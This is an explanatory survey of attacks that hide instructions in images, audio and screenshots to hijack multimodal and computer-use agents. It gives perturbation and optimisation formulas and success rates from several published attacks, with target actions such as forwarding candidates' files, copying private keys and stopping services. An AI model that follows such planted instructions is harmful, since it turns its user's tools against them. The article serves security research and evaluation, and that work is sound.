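# Imperceptible instructions in images, audio and video as an attack on multimodal AI agents

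## What the attack is and what "imperceptible" can mean

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images, audio or video as well as text and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or an operating system. Because the agent acts on what it takes in, a third party can try to steer it by planting instructions in data it processes for its user, such as a picture or a recording. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If people cannot see or hear the instructions, the user gets no warning.

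A recruiter might ask an agent that can open attachments and send email to sort job applications and draft replies. One applicant has altered the pixels of the photograph on a CV so that the agent forwards the other candidates' files to an outside address. The recruiter sees only a face in the photograph. The applicant is the attacker, and the recruiter is the user. The photograph is the carrier, the ordinary item that hides the instruction, and the change to its pixels is the perturbation.

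A jailbreak is a different attack, although it can use the same mathematics. The user is the attacker, trying to get the model past its own safety rules, and has nobody to hide a doctored image from. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this matters for setting limits on the attacker. Older work on image classifiers limited changes to images because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is unwelcome whatever the input was, so there is no obvious equivalent limit. Indirect injection resembles both cases. The agent should not forward the files whatever the photograph looks like, but the photograph still has to get past the recruiter. Any limit on the perturbation therefore has to be based on what a person would perceive.

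### How pictures and sounds reach the model

A language model works on a sequence of numerical vectors called embeddings, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). To make it accept pictures, developers add an encoder, a separate neural network that turns pixels into vectors the language model can use. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the arrangement in two open chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, roughly as follows:

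$$\text{output} = D\big(E_T(x^T)\,\|\,E_I(x^I)\big)$$

$E_T$ turns the user's text $x^T$ into embeddings, $E_I$ encodes the image $x^I$, the bars denote concatenation, and $D$ represents the layers that predict the next token. PandaGPT's encoder also handles audio, so a sound clip can replace the image. The language model receives a single sequence, with no enforced boundary between the user's request and an image from someone else.

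An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input sequence. Whatever influences the next token can therefore influence the next action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, contrasts agents with conventional software, which keeps untrusted data separate from program instructions. An agent receives both as natural language, so a web page or email it retrieves can work like code. An agent with command-line access may delete files if it follows an injected instruction, whereas a chatbot would output the wrong text.

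### Perturbations, norms and projected gradient descent

The technique for hiding instructions in pixels comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a small change to a correctly classified picture could make a neural network give it a different label, while people saw the same picture as before. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. If $x$ is the original, written as a long list of pixel values, the altered version is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The usual measure of its size is a p-norm:

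$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three p-norms in wide use. The 0-norm, a special case that the general p-norm formula doesn't cover, counts how many pixels changed. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, and it can stay small when many pixels change slightly. The infinity-norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

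These norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Take a 299-by-299-pixel greyscale picture, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one black pixel white gives a 0-norm, a 2-norm and an infinity-norm of 1 each. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 gives a 0-norm of 89,401, a 2-norm of about 9.4 and an infinity-norm of about 0.03. The faint brightening is therefore about nine times as large as the single-pixel change by the 2-norm, but only about 1/32 as large by the infinity-norm.

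In a norm-bounded threat model, the attacker may make any change whose norm stays within a set limit, usually written $\epsilon$. A conventional limit is 8/255 in the infinity norm. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range.

Within the limit, the attacker still has to find a change that works. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for testing defences. For an attacker who wants a particular output, it runs like this:

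1. Start from the carrier, often with a little random noise that stays inside the limit.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that would lower the loss.
4. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
5. Put any value that has left the permitted range back on its edge. With a limit of eight levels, a value that began at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. This is the "projection".
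6. Repeat until the output is right or the loss stops falling.

In symbols, with $y^*$ for the desired output, $\alpha$ for the step and $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y^*)\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues have a plus sign where this formula has a minus, because their attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label and any wrong label will do. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a black-box transfer attack.

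Defenders can use the same procedure to train a model on the altered images it produces. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes limited to eight levels. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. They called the robustness significant but "far from satisfactory". Eight years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still described projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack.

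### Why researchers settled on norms

According to *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), researchers first limited perturbations to a small norm to keep them imperceptible. Few checked whether a small norm had that effect. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that pixel norms match human perception well, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

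Norms are used largely because they are convenient. Computing one takes a single pass over the pixels, and the projection step under the infinity-norm only requires clipping each pixel's change to the allowed range. Measures closer to how people see already existed, such as the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists the amount of computation and the difficulty of obtaining gradients among the obstacles to using them.

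Norms also permit proof. Mangal and colleagues call a classifier $F$ locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'$$

A sound certifier reports robustness at $x$ only when this condition holds. Its certificate covers every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented, whereas a test with projected gradient descent covers only the attacks the tester ran. But deciding exactly whether the condition holds is NP-complete for deep networks, and methods based on random sampling are so slow that researchers typically test them on 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large benchmark.

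The argument for keeping norms is that they set a minimum standard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although passing proves much less. Mangal and colleagues add that nobody can write similarity of meaning as a formula, so there may never be a more faithful definition to certify models against.

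That is a good argument about testing models, but it doesn't settle what people can see, because a norm measures the size of a change and not whether a person would notice it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) called norms a poor proxy for human sight, and the experiment by Sen and colleagues later supported that view. Mostafavi, for example, still defines the image attack on agents as a norm-bounded perturbation and concludes from that alone that human overseers will find the picture benign.

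A perceptual threat model instead allows the attacker any change that people do not perceive. This requires estimating what people perceive, either with a model of perception or by testing people.

### How psychophysics measures perception

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. One of its basic quantities is the threshold. An absolute threshold is the weakest stimulus that a person can detect, and a difference threshold is the smallest change from one stimulus to another. Neither is a sharp edge. The same person looking twice at the same faint mark may report it once and miss it once, so experimenters vary the strength and plot the share of correct or positive responses. The resulting S-shaped curve is the psychometric function. For a test with two possible answers, a simple version is

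$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}F(s)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the stimulus and $F$ rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts at one half because guessing gets half the answers right. The threshold is whatever strength gives an agreed score, often 75%.

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated conditions. Sen and colleagues define it for an idealised observer with the population's median perception. For this observer, each image has its own threshold, and an altered version looks different only if the change exceeds it. For real observers, the JND depends heavily on the stated rate and conditions. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people find a difference depends on how much time they have and how motivated they are to look.

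Asking "did you see something?" is a poor way to find a threshold, because people differ in how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory separates that readiness from sensitivity. It assumes that every look produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from altered items and from originals, in standard deviations:

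$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A hit is answering "yes" to an altered item, and a false alarm is answering "yes" to an original. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose three people each look at 100 altered images and 100 originals, one at a time.

| Observer | Yes to altered images | Yes to originals | $d'$ | Expected score in 100 forced choices |
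|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 31 | 7 | 0.98 | 76 |
| Eager | 93 | 69 | 0.98 | 76 |
| Guessing | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

The cautious and eager observers are equally sensitive to the perturbation, even though their yes answers to altered images alone suggest that it is well hidden from the first and obvious to the second. The observer who said yes 90 times saw nothing. The last column shows the results for a two-alternative forced-choice test, where each trial presents an altered image and an original together and the observer must say which is which. Observers cannot answer "nothing", so a general readiness to say yes does not affect the score. With equal variability and no preference for one side, the expected proportion correct is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A score of 76% is close to the usual 75% mark, so this invented perturbation is about one JND.

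Masking occurs when one signal keeps people from seeing or hearing another that is near it in space, time or frequency. Faint noise that is visible against a clear sky may disappear in a photograph of gravel, and a loud tone can cover a quieter one close to it in pitch. An attacker who knows where masking occurs can put large changes there, but a limit that is the same for every pixel does not account for masking. Visibility also depends on how fine or coarse a pattern is, a relation known as contrast sensitivity.

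Forced choice can detect effects far too weak for anyone to report. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed 389 people pairs of pictures, each pair made from a single photograph. One picture was perturbed to push neural networks towards a label such as "cat", and the other towards a different label such as "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. When the perturbation was limited to 2 levels in 255, they chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

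This result shows that "has no effect on perception" is a far stricter standard than "goes unnoticed". It does not show that people noticed an attack at 2/255, since nobody asked them to find one. A result near 50% in a small study also cannot rule out a weak effect, because in a test of 100 independent trials, chance alone moves the score by about five percentage points in either direction.

### Indistinguishable, unnoticed, not understood

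"Imperceptible" can refer to at least three standards of hiding, which give the attacker very different amounts of freedom. Most of the basis for these distinctions comes from Gilmer and colleagues, whose classification separates changes that nobody can detect when comparing the input with the original from inputs that merely look genuine.

The strictest standard is that people cannot tell the altered item from the original. A forced-choice test with both versions present measures this directly, and $d'$ should be near zero over enough trials for the result to be meaningful. Attackers need to meet this standard least often. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable and found no compelling case. The recruiter, for example, has never seen the applicant's unaltered photograph and so cannot compare the two. Someone who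 does have the original can use a computer to compare the files, which will reveal any perturbation, however small.

Most attackers only need people to notice nothing odd when they see the altered item without the original. Testing this takes more care, because participants told to look for tampering will look harder than a recruiter skimming CVs. A reasonable design is to mix altered and untouched items, show them one at a time during an ordinary task, and ask afterwards whether anything seemed wrong. The untouched items are needed to measure the false-alarm rate. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which let participants return to the original image, differs from situations where an inspector has no original.

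Under the loosest standard, people may notice something as long as they do not understand the instruction. The best-known examples are hidden voice commands, which are harsh noises that a speech recogniser transcribes as words but a bystander cannot make out. The natural test is to count how many words participants correctly write down from what they hear or read. Participants must not know the phrase beforehand, because people can often make out degraded speech once they know what it says. An attack that passes this test may still arouse suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues argue that whether a listener would find a brief unintelligible noise more suspicious than a nearly unchanged recording depends on the setting.

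If the original looks ordinary, a perturbation that meets the strictest standard also meets the other two, but meeting a weaker standard does not guarantee meeting a stricter one. For example, listeners in a transcription test may all hear something strange even if none of them recovers a word.

### The first demonstrations, on LLaVA and PandaGPT

Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined these elements in 2023. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection through text earlier that year, and Bagdasaryan's group moved the instruction into images and sounds. They pointed out that even a chatbot with no access to the outside world is exposed, because the user may give it a picture from an email or a website.

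Writing the instruction visibly in the image, or speaking it in the recording, had no effect on these models. The researchers also could not make the encoded image resemble the embeddings of a written instruction, because the image encoder and the text embeddings came from different models, and PandaGPT's encoder compresses an entire image into a vector the size of a single text token.

What worked was to ignore the intermediate representation and optimise for the final output:

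$$\min_\delta \; L\big(D(E_T(x^T)\,\|\,E_I(x^I + \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The loss $L$ compares the model's reply with the text $y^*$ that the attacker wants. The model writes one token at a time, so the optimisation goes through $y^*$ token by token, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so they use likely questions, such as a request to describe the picture. The updates follow the sign of the gradient, as in projected gradient descent, but without the projection.

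The researchers showed two uses. In a targeted-output attack, the chatbot outputs text the attacker chose. For example, an altered sound clip made PandaGPT produce a phishing message. In dialogue poisoning, the chatbot's first reply contains an instruction. Because the chatbot keeps its replies in the conversation history, it reads that instruction again at every later turn and tends to follow it. LLaVA still answered questions about the picture correctly while following the injected instruction, whereas a classic adversarial example stops the model from understanding the image.

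These were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had white-box access to two fairly simple models, neither of which used tools, and they presented individual conversations without an attack success rate. Dialogue poisoning was also visible to the user, because the instruction appeared in the model's first reply. The researchers did not aim for stealth or limit the size of the perturbation, although in several cases the perturbation covered only an unimportant part of the picture and resembled a processing fault. They left making it imperceptible to future work.

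## Malicious image patches that take over computer-use agents

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked chatbots without tools and set no limit on the perturbation. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) targeted tool use and tested the attack under several infinity-norm limits. Its optimised images made a version of LLaVA write a call to an email tool, with the user's text in the message body. The tool was hypothetical, so a trial succeeded if the model wrote a valid call. The researchers optimised each image over 52,000 sample instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. The attack never worked with changes of up to two levels in 255, but it worked 80% of the time at four levels and 96% at 32.

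In that experiment, the model received the attacker's image directly. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, works from screenshots instead, and an outsider usually controls only a small part of the screen, such as an advertisement or the picture in a post. Bailey and colleagues tested this restriction with an easier goal, making the model output a fixed sentence. A square patch covering 7% of the picture succeeded 95% of the time when its position was fixed. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover half the picture to get a similar result.

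### From screenshot to action

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked a complete computer-use agent. They call their altered screen regions malicious image patches, or MIPs, and tried them in two places: the centre of a desktop wallpaper, and a picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. The agent came from Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment for testing such systems. It works in a cycle:

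1. The agent's software takes a screenshot.
2. A screen parser finds the text, buttons and icons. It draws a numbered box around each one and writes a list of what the boxes contain and where they are.
3. The software resizes the annotated screenshot to fit the vision-language model.
4. The model, from Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision series, receives this picture and several thousand tokens of text: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and the parser's list. It writes some reasoning, a plan and a short program.
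5. The action interface extracts the program and runs it, which moves the mouse, types text or opens applications.

The attacker can change only pixels on the original screen. Those changes must still work after parsing and resizing, and the model's output must be in the format the action interface accepts.

### Optimising the patch

The attacker first picks a target output $y$, which is a complete program in the right format. Aichberger and colleagues used one program that fills up the computer's memory (33 tokens) and another that opens a website of the attacker's choosing (52 tokens). They specified the whole program because they found that a hijacked agent steered only towards a goal often failed to write the program itself.

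Next come the permitted perturbations. For a screen of $H$ by $W$ pixels with three colour values each, they are

$$\Delta = \{\delta \odot \mathbb{1}_R \in \mathbb{Z}^{H \times W \times 3} : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

$R$ is the patch, and multiplying by $\mathbb{1}_R$ sets every change outside it to zero. $\mathbb{Z}$ means that changes are whole numbers, because a screenshot cannot store fractions of a level. The patch took up about one seventh of the screen. The attacker then solves

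$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(p,\; q(l(s, b) + \delta)),\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s + \delta) = g(s)$$

Here $s$ is the screenshot, $g$ the parser, $b$ the boxes it draws, $l$ the operation that lays them over the screenshot, $q$ the resizing, $p$ all the text and $f$ the model. As before, the loss $L$ falls as the output gets closer to $y$.

The condition on the right is needed because gradients cannot pass through the parser. The researchers ran the parser once on the clean screenshot, then optimised the pixels with the boxes already in place. This works only if the parser would draw the same boxes on the altered screen. They chose a patch area that no box crossed, because the agent's software draws the boxes later and the attacker cannot alter them. During optimisation they regularly checked whether a box had appeared inside the patch, planning to return to an earlier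 version if one had, but none did. Resizing may also block gradients, so they replaced it with a version that lets gradients through.

The researchers optimised the patch using projected gradient descent. After each step they erased any change outside the patch, rounded to whole numbers and clipped the result to the norm limit and the valid colour range. They stopped when the model gave every token of the target a likelihood above 99%.

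This stopping rule helps explain the results. A model's temperature sets how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always writes the most likely token, so a patch that meets the rule produces the whole program every time on the screen it was made for. At temperature 1, the model draws each token according to its probability, so the rule only guarantees that the probability of getting the whole program is at least $0.99^{33} \approx 0.72$ for the shorter target and $0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$ for the longer one.

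### Results on new prompts, screens and parsers

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the target exactly. The ranges below cover both locations and both target programs, with two exceptions. The researchers tested later steps of a task only with the Bluesky post, and they tested the joint attack only with the wallpaper and the shorter program.

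| Patch and test | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt and screen: same pair | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One prompt and screen: new prompts | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.31 to 0.66 |
| One prompt and screen: new screens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Universal: new prompts and screens | 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Universal: new prompts, screens and parser | 0.40 to 0.98 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| Universal: new screens, later in a task | 0.42 to 0.67 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
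| Joint attack on three models: new prompts and screens | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Same joint patch on a fourth model | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A patch made for one screen did not work on any other, even in the same position, so the researchers made universal patches, each optimised over every combination of 12 user requests and 12 screens. Optimisation took 20,000 steps for the wallpaper and 28,000 for the post, compared with 600 and 3,000 for a single screen. The universal patches worked almost as well on 12 new requests and 12 new screens as on the originals.

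The new screens were not very different from the old ones, however. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the other posts changed, but the attacker's post was always first in the feed. A real attacker could not count on this, and later work suggests that position matters a great deal. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) optimised a patch for one place on a web page and then moved it to eight neighbouring places. The patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the original place and in none of 96 at the others. The universal patches were also optimised for a fixed position. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another attack on web agents, reports that its patches also did worse at screen resolutions they had not been optimised for, and suggests random resizing and cropping during optimisation as a remedy.

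Replacing the parser changed both the boxes and the written list, and success fell by 2% to 60% at temperature 0. To test the attack at later steps, the researchers started the agent on an empty desktop with a harmless request to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky. The agent took one to ten steps to reach the site, so by then its input included a record of its earlier actions. The researchers then placed a universal patch in the screenshot. On new screens, the patch took over the agent in roughly half the trials. At temperature 1, the agent was so unreliable that it failed to reach the site in four of five runs.

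### What a limit of 25 levels establishes

The norm limit, given only in the appendix, is 25/255, so each colour value in the patch could move up or down by 25 levels, about a tenth of the full range. That is about three times the conventional limit of 8/255. Aichberger and colleagues say they took this limit from the literature on adversarial examples to keep the changes imperceptible, but they report no tests on people in the paper or its appendix. In their survey, Sen and colleagues had found the same habit of following earlier papers.

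The attack succeeded without changing any colour value by more than 25 levels, and other researchers can compare their own attacks with it under the same limit. Staying within the limit does not guarantee that a user would miss the patch. It allows a flat mid-grey area at level 128 to become a mixture of pixels anywhere between 103 and 153, and the visibility of that change depends on how well the picture masks it.

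The researchers seem to have recognised that a uniform limit on the perturbation does not guarantee invisibility, since they faded the wallpaper perturbation towards the edges of the patch to make it less visible. This lowered the average limit there to about 3/255. The Bluesky picture kept the full 25 levels throughout. The appendix also gives the average maximum change over the entire screenshot, which was 0.15% for the wallpaper and 1.16% for the post. These figures are small partly because they include the large part of the screen that the attacker never touched, so they are a poor measure of how visible the change is in the picture itself.

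The norm limit may also be too strict. A slightly grainy photograph might pass as a bad upload to someone scrolling through Bluesky, like the recruiter, who has no original to compare it with. The attacker also chooses the picture and could use a completely different one if it worked better, but the limit rules that out because it measures distance from the original.

In the attack by Dai and colleagues, the attacker controls an advertising slot about 300 pixels square. An image generator redraws the advertisement to steer the agent. The attacker then changes only the darkest 30% of the pixels, by up to 16 levels, because the researchers expect people to notice changes there least. This restriction is a rule of thumb, not a measured threshold. It lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 97.4% to 95.7%, and reduced the visible difference, as estimated by a learned measure of image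 similarity, by about a third. The researchers concede that the patch can become noticeable on a plain, light background.

They also ran a study in which 30 people each saw ten pairs of screenshots and picked the one in each pair that looked malicious. One screenshot contained their patch, and the other contained a rival attack, such as a pop-up or noise over the whole screen. People picked the patch in only 22 of 300 choices, so it was clearly less conspicuous than the rival attacks, most of which put readable text on the page. But every screenshot contained an attack, so the result does not show how often people would notice the patch on an ordinary page or suspect an unaltered one.

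### An attack without access to the model

Aichberger and colleagues needed the parameters of the model they attacked. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, assumed a black-box attacker who can send inputs to the agent but knows only roughly what it does. Their attack, CrossInject, starts from a problem that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also met: it is hard to make an image resemble a written instruction inside the model. So they have an image generator draw a scene of somebody carrying out the instruction, and they perturb the carrier until public image encoders give it similar features to that scene. With $K$ encoders $f_k$, carrier $x$ and generated scene $x_t$, the attacker solves

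$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \frac{f_k(x+\delta)}{\|f_k(x+\delta)\|_2} - \frac{f_k(x_t)}{\|f_k(x_t)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Dividing each set of features by its length leaves only its direction. The hope is that an unseen agent's encoder will respond much as the four public ones do. The perturbation limit was 16/255.

CrossInject perturbs an image, puts the instruction in plain text in a document or web page that the agent reads, and inserts an optimised string of text into the user's command. The complete attack succeeded in 8% to 97% of trials, depending on the agent, the model and the task. An earlier attack that relied on the image alone had a 0% success rate in every test.

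Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of the image's perturbation by removing it and leaving the text in place. On one task, the attack's average success rate across two agents and two models fell from 90% to 72%. Random noise of the same size did no better than an unaltered image, so the improvement depends on the perturbation's specific pattern. The perturbation therefore strengthens an attack that already works fairly well through text.

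CrossInject is a weak example of a hidden attack because a person who opened the document could read the instruction there. A third party planting a picture also would not normally have the access needed to change the user's command. The agents in the main tests wrote recipes and poems, and the injected tasks were ordinary language tasks such as editing text or judging whether a review was positive, so a successful attack did not mean that an agent had misused a tool. Wang and colleagues call the altered image visually indistinguishable from the original but report no test on people.

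### From the right text to a changed computer

*AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, returned to white-box access and looked more closely at what counts as success. Liu and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of five open models, which they ran inside agent software. The harmful goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a service. The researchers put the patches on web pages they controlled, and each agent came across them in a real browser while doing a harmless task. Across 600 cases they counted three things:

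- The model wrote the target text in 84.5% of cases.
- The agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%.
- The intended change to the computer took place in 20.3%.

In some successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then continued with the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Other attacks failed because the browser's rendering and compression disturbed the patch, the model surrounded the command with explanations that the software could not parse, or the agent typed into the wrong window. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text every time but never caused the damage, while the small model Qwen3.5-4B caused it in 55.8% of cases. All the harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, which probably helped the attacker, who also needed one.

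Aichberger and colleagues' near-perfect scores also measure how often the model wrote the program, not how often the computer then ran out of memory. They inserted the patches into screenshots digitally, so no social network had recompressed the images. However, they required an exact match, and their target text was already in the format that the action interface requires. A smaller share of their attacks would therefore probably have failed between text and action than in *AgentHijack*, though they did not measure this.

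Liu and colleagues allowed changes of about 32 levels, the largest limit among these attacks, and described the result as ordinary-looking web content. Researchers have called changes of up to 16 levels indistinguishable, 25 imperceptible and 32 ordinary-looking, without reporting any test of whether people notice them.

### Do the patches work on unseen models?

The joint attack of Aichberger and colleagues used one patch against three Llama 3.2 models: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning, and the 90-billion-parameter model with it. The patch always failed on a fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, even though that model is closely related to the other three. The patch made the target program slightly more likely on the fourth model, but this was not enough, because at temperature 0 the output fails to match if even one token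 of the program is not the model's first choice.

Earlier experiments had also found little transfer between models. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on two models at once. It worked on those models in 99.8% and 80.6% of trials but never on a third, although the loss on the third model fell noticeably. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered more than 40 models and found that jailbreak images rarely worked on models other than those used to make them, except for partial success between models that had started from identical parameters.

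By late 2026, transfer between closely related models had improved. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), patches optimised on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on upgraded or fine-tuned versions of it. Between differently built families of models, success was still only 4.5% to 23.8%. These attacks steered what an agent selected on a web page, which may be easier than dictating a complete program. Even so, a company that fine-tunes an open model should not rely on keeping the result secret to protect it.

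Closed commercial models are similarly hard to attack this way. When Dai and colleagues tried patches made on LLaVA, 8.4% worked on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5.4, writing the instruction as plain text in the same part of the page worked more often, at 13.5%. A black-box attack in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) succeeded over 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and showed some transfer between commercial models, but the paper's abstract does not claim that the injection is invisible to people.

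Making a closed model misdescribe a picture is easier than making it output a chosen command. To cause a misdescription, the attacker only has to move one image towards another in features that many encoders share. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report steady gains over earlier attacks of this kind in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. As Bailey and colleagues pointed out, such attacks change the model's input data but do not give it an instruction. To issue a command, the attacker has to make the language model output it nearly word for word, and that depends much more on the particular model.

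The attack can be harmful even if it rarely transfers. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. They add that a hijacked agent could repost the patch for other agents to find, which would make it a computer worm, but they did not build one. Attackers can also target commercial models by adding faint writing to the image instead of relying on noise alone, as Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) did in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*.

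## Faint text in images sent to commercial models

Visible instructions in images had no effect on LLaVA or PandaGPT in 2023, but some larger models follow them. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote instructions on a picture of a tiger and showed it to models of several sizes. All of them could report the text, but only the largest, such as GPT-4 and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, followed the instructions. An attacker can exploit this without gradients or the model's parameters, but must make the text too faint or too small for people to notice while keeping it readable to the model.

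Zhu's method finds the most uniform area of a picture and shifts the pixels under each letter by the maximum allowed under an infinity-norm limit, which caps the change to any pixel value. In the main test, LLaVA-NeXT had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and the faint text named a wrong one. Across 500 photographs, the model gave the attacker's answer up to 37.6% of the time with a limit of 8 levels, 65.4% with 16 and 76.6% with 32. Noise optimised on a smaller LLaVA model, or on the image encoder that the two models share, produced the attacker's answer at most 12.6% of the time. Zhu calls the text really hard to notice at 8 levels but reports no test on people.

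### Text coloured to match its background

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the commercial model GPT-4-turbo using photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They wrote 12 versions of an instruction to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. The versions succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials when printed in bright purple across the centre of the picture. Anyone could have seen that text, so these figures only compare the wordings. When the researchers shrank the purple text, the average success rate of the eight best versions fell from 38% at the largest of five sizes to zero at the smallest.

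The attack uses a segmentation model to divide a photograph into regions such as sky, wall or pavement. It favours large regions with an even texture for hiding the text, and colours the letters to match. The researchers compared three ways of doing this.

| Colour of the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel slightly brighter than the one it replaces | 10% |
| Each letter close to the average colour of the patch behind it | 25% |
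| All letters in one colour, close to the average of the region | 64% |

The first method hides text best, but it keeps the background's texture inside the letters, and the model often failed to detect them. A single colour gives the letters a clearer shape. The 64% result also depended on wording that named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them. Success fell to 41% without that wording, and to 18% when the wording was kept but the letters were exactly the region's average colour instead of 20 levels brighter.

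These colouring rules are the "stealth constraints" under which the 64% figure was obtained. Nagaraja and colleagues define the attack as a perturbation with a small norm, but they report neither a numerical limit nor a test on people. The 20-level difference doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, because it is measured from the region's average. If the text is 20 levels lighter than the average, a pixel that was 30 levels darker than the average changes by 50.

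The test was also easy because GPT-4-turbo received only the picture, with no user request that could conflict with the hidden instruction, whereas an agent sorting job applications would already have a task.

### Faint text reinforced with noise

The attack by Ding and colleagues, first posted in March 2026, combines faint text with optimised noise and limits their total change to 16 levels. It places the attacker's sentence at the centre of the image and adjusts its size and rotation during optimisation. It then adds noise computed on three public image encoders, much as CrossInject does with four. If $x'$ is the altered image, $G$ a picture of the sentence and $p$ the sentence itself, the optimisation maximises

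$$\cos\big(f(x'), f(G)\big) + \cos\big(f(x'), t(p)\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(x'), f_j(G)\big)$$

$f$ encodes a whole image, $f_j$ encodes the $j$-th of its $m$ patches, and $t$ encodes text. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The first and third terms make the altered image resemble a picture of the sentence, overall and patch by patch, and the second term brings the image closer to the sentence's meaning. The attack also keeps adjusting $G$ to keep it close to the sentence's meaning but different from the altered image.

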